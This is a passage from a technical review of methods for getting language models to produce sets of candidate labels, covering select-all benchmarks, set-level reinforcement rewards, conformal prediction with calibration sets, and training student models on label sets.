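Xu and colleagues suspect that models choose too few options because nearly all the multiple-choice questions in their training and testing have one correct answer. But the crowd workers also chose too few, so part of the explanation may be that anyone who selects only the options they feel sure of will tend to leave some out.

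### What changes to the prompt did

To find out where the difficulty lay, Xu and colleagues tried different prompts on three of the models and averaged the results.

| Prompt | Exact match | Count error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.0% | −0.25 |
| With worked examples | 28.4% | −0.42 |
| Examine each option in turn | 30.5% | −0.64 |
| State the average number of correct options in the benchmark | 27.3% | −0.40 |
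| State the number of correct options for this question | 53.95% | −0.08 |

Telling the models how many options were correct added 21 points. They then only had to rank the options and take the top few, so without the count they must often have ranked the options correctly but chosen the wrong cut-off. They still failed on nearly half of the questions when given the count, so the cut-off was not the only problem.

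Asking about each option in turn did not help. It raised precision slightly, from 84.6% to 86.3%, but the models became stricter and left out even more. Similarly, replacing one request for a set of labels with a separate judgment on each label may produce too narrow a set, even if each judgment is sound.

In another test, Xu and colleagues split each question into several with one correct answer each. A question with three correct and six incorrect options became three questions, each with one of the correct options and all six incorrect ones. The models got every part right for 45.5% of the original questions, again well above the standard 33.0%.

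They then built a procedure that gives the model a clear way to stop. It picks the most probable option, removes it from the list, adds "None of the above" and asks again. It ends when the model picks "None of the above" or when an option's probability triggers a cut-off. The procedure also corrects for the model's bias toward particular option letters. With the small model Phi-3 7B, it reached an exact match of 29.3%, compared with 25.5% for a yes/no question about every option and 3.0% for a cut-off on the first-step probabilities. It took about 6,300 model calls for the whole benchmark, compared with 15,500 for the yes/no questions. A similar loop might work for set answers, with "none of the remaining labels is plausible" as the stopping option, though it would need testing.

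### Why completeness is a different problem

Every SATA-Bench question has several correct options, and the model is told this in the prompt. Annotators removed the questions they found ambiguous. The right number of options therefore depends on the question, and a model that knows the subject perfectly should still select four options when four are correct. In a TREC set answer, the right number of types depends on how much the model doesn't know, so a model with perfect knowledge should name only one type for an unambiguous question.

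Doubt can have opposite effects on select-all questions and set answers. A wrong selection makes a select-all answer wrong, which is a reason to leave out uncertain options. When a model gives a set of possible labels, doubt about the leading label is a reason to add another. Listing only what seems certain lowers recall on SATA-Bench, and in labelling it would produce single-label answers on the items that need a second label.

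The benchmark does not show that set answers are too narrow. With the all-possible prompt, GPT-3.5 often named two labels when only one could count as correct. But models may still have trouble choosing how many labels to include in a set answer. A model that ranks a question's options well but can't determine that four are correct may be no better at determining when a third label is too unlikely to include.

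The SATA-Bench models date from April 2025 or earlier, but newer tests of other kinds show that the difficulty remains. *TCMQA* (Huang, Lin and Lin, 2026) tested 29 small open-weight models on licensing exams in traditional Chinese medicine, which include 2,386 questions with more than one correct option. Most of the models again had higher precision than recall. On these questions, the best model selected an average of 3.40 options, close to the correct average of 3.50, but it got only 55% of them completely right, compared with 80% of the questions with a single correct option. Some weaker models selected too few options and others too many.

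*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on choosing the best explanation for a set of observations, with either one selection or several allowed. Allowing several lowered every model's score, by between 4 and 28 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only OpenAI model in the test, lost 9. These answers had to match the reference set exactly, so an extra selection counted as an error just as a missing one did. The lower scores show that letting models choose how many explanations to select creates new ways to be wrong, but they don't show whether the models selected more when they found a question hard.

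### How training for one answer suppresses the others

Some of the difficulty may come from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model is trained on many questions like "What is bipolar disorder?", and the reference label is "entity" for 45% of them, "description" for 40%, and each of the other four types for an equal share of the remaining 15%. If the model always answers "entity", its average reward is 0.45. If it varies its answers in proportion to those chances, it averages only about 0.37 (0.45² + 0.40² plus a little for the rest). Training therefore pushes it towards always giving the most likely label, and "description" disappears from its replies although it is almost as likely to be correct.

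Repeated sampling then recovers little, because the model gives the same answer again and again. Puri and colleagues proposed rewarding the whole set instead. The model writes K different answers, A = {a₁, …, a_K}, in one reply. If Y* is the set of correct answers, the reward is

R(A, Y*) = 1[a₁ ∈ Y*] + 1[a₂ ∈ Y*] + … + 1[a_K ∈ Y*]

where each term is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A separate reward for format discourages repeats. With K = 1 this is the ordinary reward for one answer. With K = 2, the best reply to the bipolar disorder questions is "entity, description", which earns an average of 0.85, and training no longer has a reason to suppress the second label.

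Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B this way with K = 3. They tested it on the diagnosis questions and on the factual questions with missing background (a modified version of the HotPotQA dataset). The table compares it with the same model trained to give one answer.

| Training and request | Diagnosis: correct answers | Diagnosis: first answer right | HotPotQA: correct answers | HotPotQA: first answer right |
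|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for one answer, sampled three times | 0.62 | 50% | 0.17 | 19% |
| Trained for one answer, asked for a list of three | 0.67 | 42% | 0.23 | 17% |
| Trained for sets of three | 0.79 | 42% | 0.27 | 19% |

For the repeated samples, "first answer" means one of the three picked at random. On the diagnosis questions, the set-trained model's second and third answers added about 0.37 correct diagnoses per case (0.79 minus 0.42). Two more samples from the single-answer model added about 0.12, because they mostly repeated the first. With a budget of 30 answers per question, the set-trained model produced about eight different answers on average, and the single-answer model produced about four.

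The first answer from the model trained to give sets was eight points less accurate than the answer from the model trained to give one, so a user who needs a single diagnosis would do better with the single-answer model. Part of the reason may be that a list gets the same reward whether the most likely diagnosis comes first or last, so the model isn't trained to put its best answer first. But the single-answer model's accuracy also fell to 42% when it had to write a list, so the loss seems to come from writing three answers at once, and training for sets did not remove it.

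The loss did not appear on the modified HotPotQA questions, where the first answer was right 19% of the time under both kinds of training. Small differences on that dataset deserve little weight, because the table gives 0.17 for all three samples and 19% for one, and three samples can't contain fewer correct answers than one of them does. On a third task, writing short computer programs, the first answer improved from 29% to 49%. The loss seems to depend on the task, and none of the three tasks is text labelling.

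### A fixed number of answers

This training does not teach the model to give more answers when it is unsure, because K is fixed at three for every question. Letting K vary would not be enough with this reward. An extra answer can raise the total but never lower it, so the best policy would be to list as many answers as possible. Adding a penalty for each answer, like the penalty λ on set size that Chzhen and colleagues describe, would change that.

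Puri and colleagues instead let confidence carry the doubt. In a second version of the training, the model gives a confidence qᵢ for each answer, and the reward becomes

R(A, Y*) − (1/K) × [(q₁ − c₁)² + … + (q_K − c_K)²]

where cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 otherwise. The model loses reward for confidence in wrong answers and for doubt about right ones. A program can then shorten the list by dropping answers with low confidence, so that easy questions end up with fewer.

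Whether that works depends on how accurate the confidences are. Together, the model's confidences in its three answers imply a chance that at least one is correct. On the diagnosis questions, that chance differed from the actual rate by only 2 percentage points on average. On the modified HotPotQA questions, it differed by 44 points. The correct answer was among the three less than 30% of the time, but the model tended to make its confidences add up to 100%, as if one of them had to be right. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a habit the model had before reinforcement learning, which could in principle have removed it but didn't.

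The correct label is always on the fixed list, but it may well not be among the three the model names. If the model divided all its confidence among those three, it would leave none for the other labels, and the set would look most reliable on the items the model was least able to label correctly.

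## Setting the width of the answer to reach a chosen hit rate

Prompting a model for a set of labels does not guarantee how often the set will contain the correct one. Across the six datasets that Xia and colleagues labelled with GPT-3.5, the all-possible prompt's hit rate ranged from 79% to 99%, and nobody could have predicted those figures from the prompt. With conformal prediction, the user first chooses a hit rate, such as 90%, and then calculates how wide the answers must be to reach it. The calculation requires a batch of items with known labels, called the calibration set, and a score for every possible label of each item.

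### The procedure

Let n be the number of known items and α the miss rate the user will accept, so a 90% target hit rate means α = 0.1.

1. **Score the known items.** The score of each item is one minus the probability that the model gave to its correct label. A high score means that the model thought the correct label unlikely.
2. **Find the threshold.** Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
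3. **Build the new answers.** For a new item, score every label in the same way and include each one whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 items whose labels are known and a 90% target, the threshold is the 90th lowest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose that score is 0.85. The table shows this threshold applied to a news story.

| Label | Probability | Score | In the answer? |
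|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 0.55 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Technology | 0.25 | 0.75 | Yes |
| World | 0.12 | 0.88 | No |
| Sport | 0.08 | 0.92 | No |

The answer is "business, technology". In effect, the answer includes every label with a probability of at least 15%, so a story with 97% on sport would get one label and a story with four nearly equal probabilities would get all four. In a task with 77 labels, every label may fall below 15%, which leaves the answer empty. Adding the top label then can only raise the hit rate.

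If the new item is drawn at random from the same collection as the 99 known items, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any position among the 100 scores. The answer contains the correct label if that score is in one of the first 90 positions, because it is then no higher than the threshold. The chance of this is 90%, and ties can only increase it. If there are too few known items, the threshold's rank is larger than the number of known items, and the answer has to include every label. A 90% target therefore needs at least 9 known items, a 95% target 19 and a 99% target 99.

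This argument doesn't require the probabilities to be accurate. Li and Roth's classifier relied on accurate probabilities because it added labels until their probabilities totalled 95%. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tried a similar rule on language models that chose a robot's next action from a short list. On one task, adding actions until their probabilities totalled 58% produced sets that contained a correct action 76% of the time. On another, a threshold of 76% produced sets that contained one 87% of the time. With conformal prediction, the hit rate was within two percentage points of the target on both tasks.

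Poor probabilities make conformal sets wider rather than lowering their hit rate. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last options on Ren and colleagues' lists but still reached a hit rate of 87% against a target of 85%. Its sets averaged 2.50 actions, compared with 2.22 for Google's PaLM 2, which had the same hit rate.

The user can also choose a different score. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) describes adaptive prediction sets, which rank the labels from most to least probable and score each one by adding its probability to those of the labels above it. The scores for the news story would be 0.55, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. This resembles Li and Roth's rule, except that the known items determine where to stop. The guarantee is the same, but the sets may be wider or narrower. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) found that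 this score ruled out almost nothing on questions with four options, where the sets averaged 4.0 options.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% hit rate is guaranteed only as an average over items like those with known labels, not for any particular item. If half the items are easy and half are doubtful, the sets could contain the correct label for 99% of the easy ones and 81% of the doubtful ones.

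A hit rate of 90% overall does not guarantee 90% for each label. If only 2% of questions ask about abbreviations, the sets could leave out "abbreviation" every time it was correct and still reach 90% overall. A researcher can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold for each label from the known items that have it. But each label then needs enough known items, which are hard to collect when there are 77 labels and some are rare.

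The average is also over the random choice of known items. A batch of 99 might happen to be easy and produce a threshold that is too strict. Across batches, the true hit rate for a 90% target has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 99 known items and 1.5 points with 400. Someone who calibrates once and then labels a million texts gets the hit rate from that one batch for all of them.

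A stricter version of the method, used in *Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024), sets the threshold so that the hit rate reaches the target with a chosen probability over the draw of known items. With 99 known items and a 90% target, the ordinary procedure allows the sets to miss the correct label on nine. To be 95% sure that the true hit rate is at least 90%, a researcher can allow only four misses, which requires wider sets. Ren and colleagues used 400 known items and a similar adjustment to be 99% sure of reaching their target. Labelling the known items for their experiments took between one and a half and four hours.

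### An early test on exam questions

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) applied the procedure to Llama 13B, an open-weight model, on exam questions from 16 subjects in the MMLU benchmark. They read the probabilities of the letters A to D directly from the model and averaged them over ten prompts. They used half the questions in each subject, sometimes only about 50, as known items and tested on the other half. Over 100 random splits, the sets reached the 90% target on average in every subject. The table shows how wide the sets had to be in five of the subjects.

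| Subject | Average options in the set, 90% target | Average options in the set, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| High school biology | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Professional medicine | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Sets of randomly chosen options would need to include 3.6 of the four options on average to reach 90%, so the sets for formal logic met the target but gave the user almost no information. A more accurate model than Llama 13B, which is now very old, would reach the target with smaller sets.

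The model's top choice was less often right when the set was larger, both across subjects and within each one. Sets with one option were correct close to 90% of the time in most subjects. Set size tracked the model's uncertainty because the sets were built directly from its probabilities and didn't depend on how many options it wrote. Those probabilities were also fairly accurate, with a calibration error between 1% and 7%. Models with further training as assistants may do worse, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues traced most of the overconfidence they measured to that training.

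Kumar and colleagues also calibrated on one subject and tested on another. When they calibrated on high school computer science, the sets for business ethics contained the correct answer only about 83% of the time. The hit rate dropped less between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

The hit rate can fall even when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su calibrated four open-weight models on questions they answered alone, then added invented messages in which other AI systems all gave the same wrong answer. The hit rate fell from 90% to 74%. A similar drop could occur in a labelling pipeline that calibrates a model on texts alone and later shows it other annotators' labels.

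Calibration is well suited to labelling a fixed collection of texts, because a researcher can draw the items with known labels at random from that collection. The main risks are that the prompt or model changes after calibration, or that new texts differ from the old ones.

### When the probabilities are hidden

Many companies that sell access to language models don't reveal a probability for every label. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, treats conformal prediction with and without these probabilities as two separate approaches.

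Some services reveal the probabilities of the most likely next words. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) used them to calculate conformal scores for GPT models on medical questions, with a target hit rate of 90% and 30% of the data for calibration. These probabilities may be enough when the answer is one of a few letters, but in a task with 77 labels, the correct one may not be among the words shown.

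The other main approach uses label frequencies from repeated answers in place of probabilities, so a label in 12 of 20 replies gets 0.60. Yang and Liu (2025), in *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings*, tested this with 20 replies per question on six small open-weight models, whose true probabilities they could check. They used the spread of the replies to tell right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU, a wrong answer had more spread-out replies than a right one 67% of the time, where chance is 50%. Using the model's own probabilities gave 66%, so frequencies were about as informative as probabilities, though neither was very good.

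Yang and Liu also report that their conformal sets kept the miss rate within the chosen limits, but their formula uses the model's output score, and they don't say whether they replaced it with frequencies. The article also gives the rank rounded down instead of up. With 100 known items and a 90% target, rounding down guarantees a hit rate of only 90/101, or 89.1%.

Unlike probabilities, frequencies are zero for every label that never appears, so the procedure cannot distinguish a plausible label that the model happened to omit from an absurd one. On about 18% of TREC questions, none of GPT-3.5's 20 repeated answers gave the correct type. Calibrating on those frequencies with a 90% target would set the threshold at 1, the worst possible score, because more than a tenth of the known items would have that score. Every question would then get all six types. An 80% target would probably still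 give useful sets.

A second signal that ranks the missing labels would help. For example, a researcher could use a separate batch of items with known labels to find which labels the model most often confuses, and rank those first. LofreeCP, a method for free-text answers, takes a related approach by combining answer frequencies with how similar the answers are in meaning and how much the replies vary.

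### Targets that cannot be met

In labelling, the set can always grow to include every label. Open questions have no full list of possible answers, so if the model never produces the correct one, no threshold can put it in the set.

*Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* calculates the lowest miss rate that a given number of samples can support. If F is the number of known questions with no correct answer among the samples, the floor is

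F / (n + 1)

The calibration step then chooses the narrowest sets for which

(misses on known items + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 allows for the new question also being a miss, so the usable floor is slightly higher than the stated one. With 99 known questions, 12 of which have no correct answer among the samples, the stated floor is 12%, but the lowest miss rate the calibration step can guarantee is 13%.

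The experiments used 20 samples per question, six datasets and five open-weight models. Targets above the floor held, while those below it generally failed. Taking more samples lowered the floor, but by less with each increase.

The floor can be very high on hard questions. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) had each model write five rewordings of every question and answer each one ten times, giving 50 answers per question. The target hit rate was 90%. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on three sets of factual questions and one set of ambiguous instructions (AmbigInst).

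| Question set | Correct answer among the 50 samples | Hit rate of the conformal sets | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

On the factual questions, the sets contained the correct answer whenever the model had produced it, but they still fell far short of the target hit rate. They averaged fewer than two distinct answers, which suggests that the 50 samples mostly repeated one another. A model four times the size did not help much. Across Azizi's six datasets, the share of questions with a correct answer among the samples rose from 61% with Qwen3-8B to 66% with Qwen3-32B, and on SimpleQA it was still about 37%.

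Azizi also tested a label that means "the correct answer may be missing" and counted it as a hit whenever the correct answer was missing. By this measure the average hit rate was 92%, but the method added the label on 46% of questions, and the correct answer was missing in only 57% of those cases. A hit rate that counts such a label is not comparable with one that requires the correct answer itself.

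The hit rate of prompted sets has a similar upper limit. Ranking or shortening GPT-3.5's all-possible sets for the banking messages could not raise their hit rate above 80%, so reaching a 90% target would require adding labels that the model did not name.

### Calibrating a prompted set

Conformal prediction can also calibrate sets of labels that a model writes itself. It needs a series of answers for each item, from narrow to wide, each containing all the labels of the one before. The researcher then finds the narrowest step in the series that satisfies the inequality above on the items whose correct labels are known.

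The simplest way to get a series of wider and wider answers is to ask the model to rank the labels. Suppose the allowed miss rate is 10%, and on 99 known questions the correct label is ranked first 72 times, second 13 times, third 8 times and lower 6 times. Taking the top two labels gives 14 misses, and (14 + 1)/100 = 15%, which is too high. Taking the top three gives 6 misses, and (6 + 1)/100 = 7%, so every new question gets three labels. The hit rate is now guaranteed, but calibration has only chosen K for a prompt that asks for K guesses, so easy and hard questions get the same number of labels.

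To vary the width, the researcher needs something that differs between items. There are several options:

- **Stated probabilities.** The model gives a probability for every label, and the procedure treats these like any other scores. They can be badly overconfident without affecting the guarantee, although the sets will be wide if they rank the labels poorly. Many models state round numbers, so several labels may tie at the threshold and make the sets wider than necessary.
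- **Repeated sets.** The researcher asks for a set ten or twenty times and scores each label by the share of replies that include it. A plausible second choice may appear in most of these sets even if it would never appear in repeated single-label answers, so fewer correct labels should end up with a frequency of zero.
- **Two prompts.** The first step is the single-label answer, the second adds the labels from an all-possible answer, and the third is the full list. This takes two calls per item but allows only three widths. On TREC, GPT-3.5's all-possible sets missed about 11 questions in a hundred, so the second step would probably meet an 85% target. A 90% target allows only nine misses among 99 known items, and if the second step had ten, every question would get all six types.

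The known items have to go through the same process as the new ones, with the same prompt, model version and number of calls. The researcher should also choose the prompt using different items, because picking the wording that does best on the calibration set would make the threshold look safer than it is. Azizi separates the data this way, using one part to tune the score and another to set the threshold.

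When the labels form a hierarchy, a wide answer can name a broader category instead of listing its members. Zhang and colleagues calibrate sets that allow this. For "What do bats eat?", the answer "food, plant or animal" could become "entity", which is easier to read but also covers every other class of entity.

### Prompted and conformal sets compared

The table compares a plain prompted set with the two main forms of conformal prediction.

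| | Prompted set | Conformal, with probabilities | Conformal, with frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known items needed | None | About 50 to several hundred in the studies above | The same |
| Calls per item | 1 | 1, or more to average over prompts | Usually 20 to 50 |
| Control over width | Only through the wording | The user sets the hit rate | The user sets the hit rate, but high targets may require the full list |
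| Guarantee | None | Average hit rate on items like the known ones | The same |

The known items add little to the total number of calls. With 20 repeated answers per item, 99 known items take about 2,000 calls, while 10,000 new texts take 200,000. A prompted set saves less labelled data than it seems to, because a careful user would check it on known items anyway and could use the same items to calibrate it.

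Ren and colleagues compared the two approaches on robot tasks rather than text labelling. A simulated robot arm received vague instructions, such as an order to move "a few blocks". PaLM 2 wrote four possible actions, and a program added "an option not listed here". One method built a conformal set from the model's probabilities, and another asked the model to write the set itself, as in "Prediction set: [A, C]". If a set had more than one action, the robot asked a person to choose. The researchers ran 200 trials of each method for each of three kinds of vagueness.

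The conformal sets came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. When Ren and colleagues compared success rates with set sizes, the sets the model wrote itself performed worst, and users could not adjust them. Sets built from the frequencies of 20 answers did well at lower success rates but stopped improving, because sometimes none of the 20 answers was the correct action. The test used one model from 2023 and one task, so it is weak evidence about how well current models would do at labelling.

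*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, with one ambiguous and one clear instruction in each pair. It compared three conformal methods, including Ren and colleagues' method and LofreeCP, with a prompt that asked for one action and the word "Certain" or "Uncertain". In contrast to the earlier results, the prompt found the intended action more often than the conformal methods in most cases across GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models. The conformal sets were usually about the same size for the ambiguous and clear versions of a task.

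Ivanova and colleagues blame the models' probabilities, which heavily favoured the first choice. Conformal prediction can correct the average hit rate for this, but it cannot make the probabilities distinguish a vague instruction from a clear one. The simple prompt also names only one action, so it is not a set prompt.

Neither experiment shows which approach gives narrower sets for labelling. To find out, a researcher could measure the hit rate of an all-possible prompt on TREC, calibrate conformal sets to the same hit rate, and compare the average number of labels. For GPT-3.5, the conformal sets would be narrower if they reached an 89% hit rate with fewer than 1.70 labels per question.

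## Turning a set into a single decision

Many uses of labels need exactly one per item. A bank, for example, can send a customer's message to only one team. A set answer therefore needs a second step, in which something picks one label from the set. If h is the hit rate of the sets, and r is the share of those hits on which the second step picks the correct label, then

final accuracy = h × r

Asking for a single label gives an accuracy of A, so the two steps are worthwhile only if r is higher than A / h. On TREC, GPT-3.5's single labels were right 71% of the time, and its all-possible sets contained the correct type 89% of the time. The second step therefore has to pick correctly from more than 80% of the sets that contain the correct type. Picking at random would give a final accuracy of only 54% to 60%, assuming that no set had more than two labels.

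The model that wrote the set can choose one label from it, or a program can count votes across several sets. A researcher can also train a student model on the sets, or ask a person or a stronger model to choose.

### Letting the model choose from its own set

Xia and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 its own sets, told it that the answer "belongs to one of the following classes" and asked it to select the correct one. Almost all of the sets' gain over single labels disappeared. Averaged over six datasets, single labels were right 74.79% of the time. The hit rate was 8.4 points higher for the add-if-unsure sets and 14.2 points higher for the all-possible sets. After GPT-3.5 chose from these sets, its accuracy was 75.42% and 74.96%, only 0.6 and 0.2 points higher than with single labels.

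On Banking, choosing from a set beat asking once by 2.3 points with the add-if-unsure prompt and 1.3 points with the all-possible prompt. On RCT, it was worse by 2.0 and 1.5 points, respectively. On TREC, the add-if-unsure sets kept half of their gain, but that gain was only 3.6 points because few of the sets had a second label.

The second request gives the model no new information about the text. If the model favours entity for "What is bipolar disorder?" when given six types, it will probably still favour entity when given two. The shorter list helps only when the model would otherwise have chosen one of the excluded labels. The prompt can also mislead the model because it states that the answer is in the set, and 11% of the all-possible sets on TREC did not contain the answer.

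Current models might choose better, because many of them reason through the options before they answer. But when GPT-3.5 labelled texts without worked examples, telling it to think step by step lowered its average accuracy from 72.1% to 70.8%.

### Voting over repeated sets

A program can also ask the model for a set several times and pick the label that appears in the most replies. This works like approval voting, in which voters name every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most approvals wins.

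Suppose a model answers the question "Who was Galileo?" ten times. With a single-label prompt, it answers "description" six times and "human" four times, so the majority vote is wrong. With a set prompt, it answers "description, human" five times, "human" four times and "description" once. Approval voting, which counts one vote for every label in each set, gives "human" nine votes and "description" six, so the correct type wins. Approval voting can also go wrong, because a loose label such as "entity" might appear in nearly every set even though it is the best choice for few questions.

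Xia and colleagues tested voting over up to 40 sets per item on TREC and Banking. Voting over sets was more accurate on both datasets than voting over the same number of single labels. Accuracy rose most between one reply and five, probably because a single reply gives every label in the set one vote, so the labels tie. Voting over five single labels barely changed accuracy, which was 71.06% on TREC and 66.08% on Banking, compared with 71.07% and 66.08% for asking once.

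### Training a student model on the sets

CanDist, the method Xia and colleagues propose, trains a small student model on the sets and then uses the student to label the texts. The student was RoBERTa-Base, a 2019 text model, or, for the medical abstracts, a biomedical version of it.

The method relies on regularities across many items. Suppose three questions that begin with "Who was" have the sets "human, description", "human" and "human, entity". All three sets contain "human", while the wrong labels vary. Neural networks tend to learn regular patterns before they memorize exceptions, so the student should come to favour "human" on such questions.

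Training proceeds as follows:

1. **Start with equal weights.** For the set "human, description", the training target is 50% for each label and zero for the rest.
2. **Shift weight towards the label the student finds likely.** Suppose the student now gives 45% to human, 30% to description and 25% to types outside the set. The program drops the outside types and divides by the remaining 75%, so the new target is 60% human and 40% description. It repeats this throughout training.
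3. **Set aside suspect sets.** If the student's top label is outside the set, the set may have missed the correct label. The program removes the item from the main part of the training.
4. **Sharpen the targets of reliable items.** Within each predicted class, the program selects the 40% to 60% of items whose predictions are closest to their targets. It then raises each weight in the target to the power of 1/0.85 and rescales the results, which turns 60% and 40% into about 62% and 38%.
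5. **Bring back some of the suspect items.** If the student becomes very confident about an item it had set aside, with a threshold of at least 95%, its own label becomes the target.

In symbols, if p is the student's probability for each label and s is the set, the target in step 2 for a label j in the set is

qⱼ = pⱼ / (sum of pₖ over all labels k in s)

The trained student can give any label on the list, so it can correct a set that left out the right one.

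To see what each part contributes, Xia and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured the student's accuracy on new texts. All versions used label sets from the all-possible prompt.

| Training method | TREC | Banking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the sets | 82.47% | 71.40% |
| + weights follow the student's predictions | 85.47% | 74.88% |
| + suspect sets removed | 86.60% | 75.13% |
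| + reliable items sharpened, selected from all classes together | 87.07% | 74.99% |
| + reliable items selected within each class | 87.40% | 75.70% |
| + confident items brought back | 87.80% | 75.97% |

Reweighting accounts for more than half of the improvement on TREC and about three quarters of it on Banking. An ordinary student trained on GPT-3.5's single labels reached 81.00% on TREC and 72.40% on Banking. Without reweighting, training on the sets did slightly better than this on one dataset and slightly worse on the other.

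Reweighting is also limited when the same wrong label accompanies the correct one in every set, since the sets then don't distinguish between them. If the student assigns the wrong label a slightly higher probability early on, the gap could grow, because the student's own predictions determine its next target.

### How much the sets add to distillation

Training a student on a larger model's output is called distillation, and it can improve accuracy even with single labels. The larger model's mistakes are often less regular than its correct labels, so the student learns the general pattern without picking up some of the mistakes. A fair test of the sets therefore compares a student trained on sets with one trained on single labels. The best single-label method that Xia and colleagues tested on TREC was FreeAL, an earlier technique designed to cope with wrong labels. The table shows accuracy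 on the 500 TREC test questions.

| Teacher | Teacher asked once | Student trained on single labels (FreeAL) | Student trained on all-possible sets (CanDist) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0% | 82.7% | 85.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 93.8% | 96.4% |

With GPT-4o, the student trained on sets was 8.8 points more accurate than its teacher. Distillation from single labels gives 6.2 of those points, so at most 2.6 can come from the sets, or 13 answers on 500 questions. Some of those 13 may instead come from other differences in how the two methods train the student.

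Accuracy on new questions matters for a reusable classifier, but a researcher labelling a fixed collection needs to know how accurate the student is on the texts the teacher labelled. The next table gives that accuracy for GPT-3.5 on all six datasets.

| Dataset | Asked once | Model chooses from its own set | Student, single labels (FreeAL) | Student, all-possible sets (CanDist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
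| TREC | 71.1% | 71.0% | 78.2% | 79.7% |
| Medical Abstracts | 62.3% | 63.2% | 62.9% | 63.8% |
| Banking | 66.1% | 67.4% | 71.4% | 72.9% |
| AGNews | 88.7% | 88.2% | 89.6% | 89.3% |
| RCT | 65.2% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 68.9% |
| DBpedia | 95.4% | 96.3% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Average | 74.8% | 75.0% | 77.9% | 78.9% |

The all-possible sets raised the hit rate by 14.2 points on average, and the student trained on them was 4.1 points more accurate than asking once. FreeAL gained 3.1 points from single labels, so the advantage specific to sets is about one point. Sets from the add-if-unsure prompt did about as well, averaging 79.1%.

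On Medical Abstracts, the all-possible sets contained the correct label 27 percentage points more often than single labels were correct, but the student gained only 1.5 points. A student trained on human labels scored 64.5% on new abstracts, barely above CanDist's 64.2%. The limit there is probably the dataset's labels or the student model, which better sets would not fix. On Banking, however, human labels gave 93.3% and CanDist 76.0%, so someone who can afford human labels would do far better with them.

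CanDist also needs some human labels in practice. Xia and colleagues used each dataset's labelled validation set to choose the learning rate and thresholds. The method needs little computing time. One pass through the TREC questions took 79 seconds, so the full 50 passes take a little over an hour.

### Which sets make the best training data

A higher hit rate does not guarantee a better student. Xia and colleagues trained students with the same procedure on sets from several sources and tested them on TREC.

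| Source of the sets | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 repeated answers | 81.40% |
| 10 repeated answers | 81.73% |
| 20 repeated answers | 82.27% |
| 40 repeated answers | 82.33% |
| 5 orders of examples | 81.27% |
| 5 prompt formats | 82.67% |
| Add-if-unsure prompt | 83.13% |
| All-possible prompt | 87.80% |

Pooling forty answers gave a hit rate almost ten points higher than the add-if-unsure prompt, but the student trained on the pooled answers was slightly less accurate. The difference is only four test questions, so it is safer to conclude that the extra hits did not help than that they did harm. Only the all-possible prompt stands out. The extra hits from pooling may not have helped because pooled answers repeat the teacher's most consistent mistakes, which the student can learn as regular patterns.

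However, the ranking of the two set prompts is not stable. On the TREC questions that GPT-3.5 had labelled, the student trained on add-if-unsure sets was more accurate than the one trained on all-possible sets (80.9% versus 79.7%). The all-possible prompt did better only on the test questions.

Replacing the model's own examples with human-labelled ones in the all-possible prompt raised the student's accuracy to 90.47% on TREC, but barely changed it on Banking, from 75.97% to 76.04%. A researcher with a hundred human labels could therefore improve accuracy on some tasks by using them as examples.

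### A theorem about pairs of labels

Xia and colleagues also prove a theorem that compares training on the teacher's most probable label with training on its two most probable labels. In the model they analyse, a prediction depends on the label recorded for that item, which the model partly memorizes, and on the labels recorded for similar items. The model corrects a wrong label only if the labels of similar items outweigh the memorized one.

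Suppose that 48% of the questions whose correct type is description are labeled "description", 42% are labeled "entity" and 10% have another label, so the correct label leads by 6 points. According to the theorem, a student trained on single labels gets every question right only if the correct label's lead in every class exceeds a certain margin, while a student trained on pairs needs only a lead above zero. When a description question is wrongly labeled "entity", its pair is "description, entity". Memorizing that pair favours neither label, so the student's answer depends on similar questions.

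The margin is θ / (φ − θ), where

θ = (1 − a) / (Cmλ + 1 − a)

φ = (m(a − b)/C + 1 − a) / (Cmλ + m(a − b)/C + 1 − a)

C is the number of labels, m is the number of items, and λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the student's weights small. Two items have similarity a if they belong to the same class and b otherwise.

With six labels, a = 0.5, b = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, the margin is about 9 points for 1,000 items. The 6-point lead is too small for single labels but large enough for pairs. With 10,000 items, the margin is 0.9 points, so both students get everything right. The theorem assumes that the number of items grows without limit. If λ stays fixed, the margin then shrinks to zero and pairs lose their advantage. They keep it only if the penalty weakens as the dataset grows.

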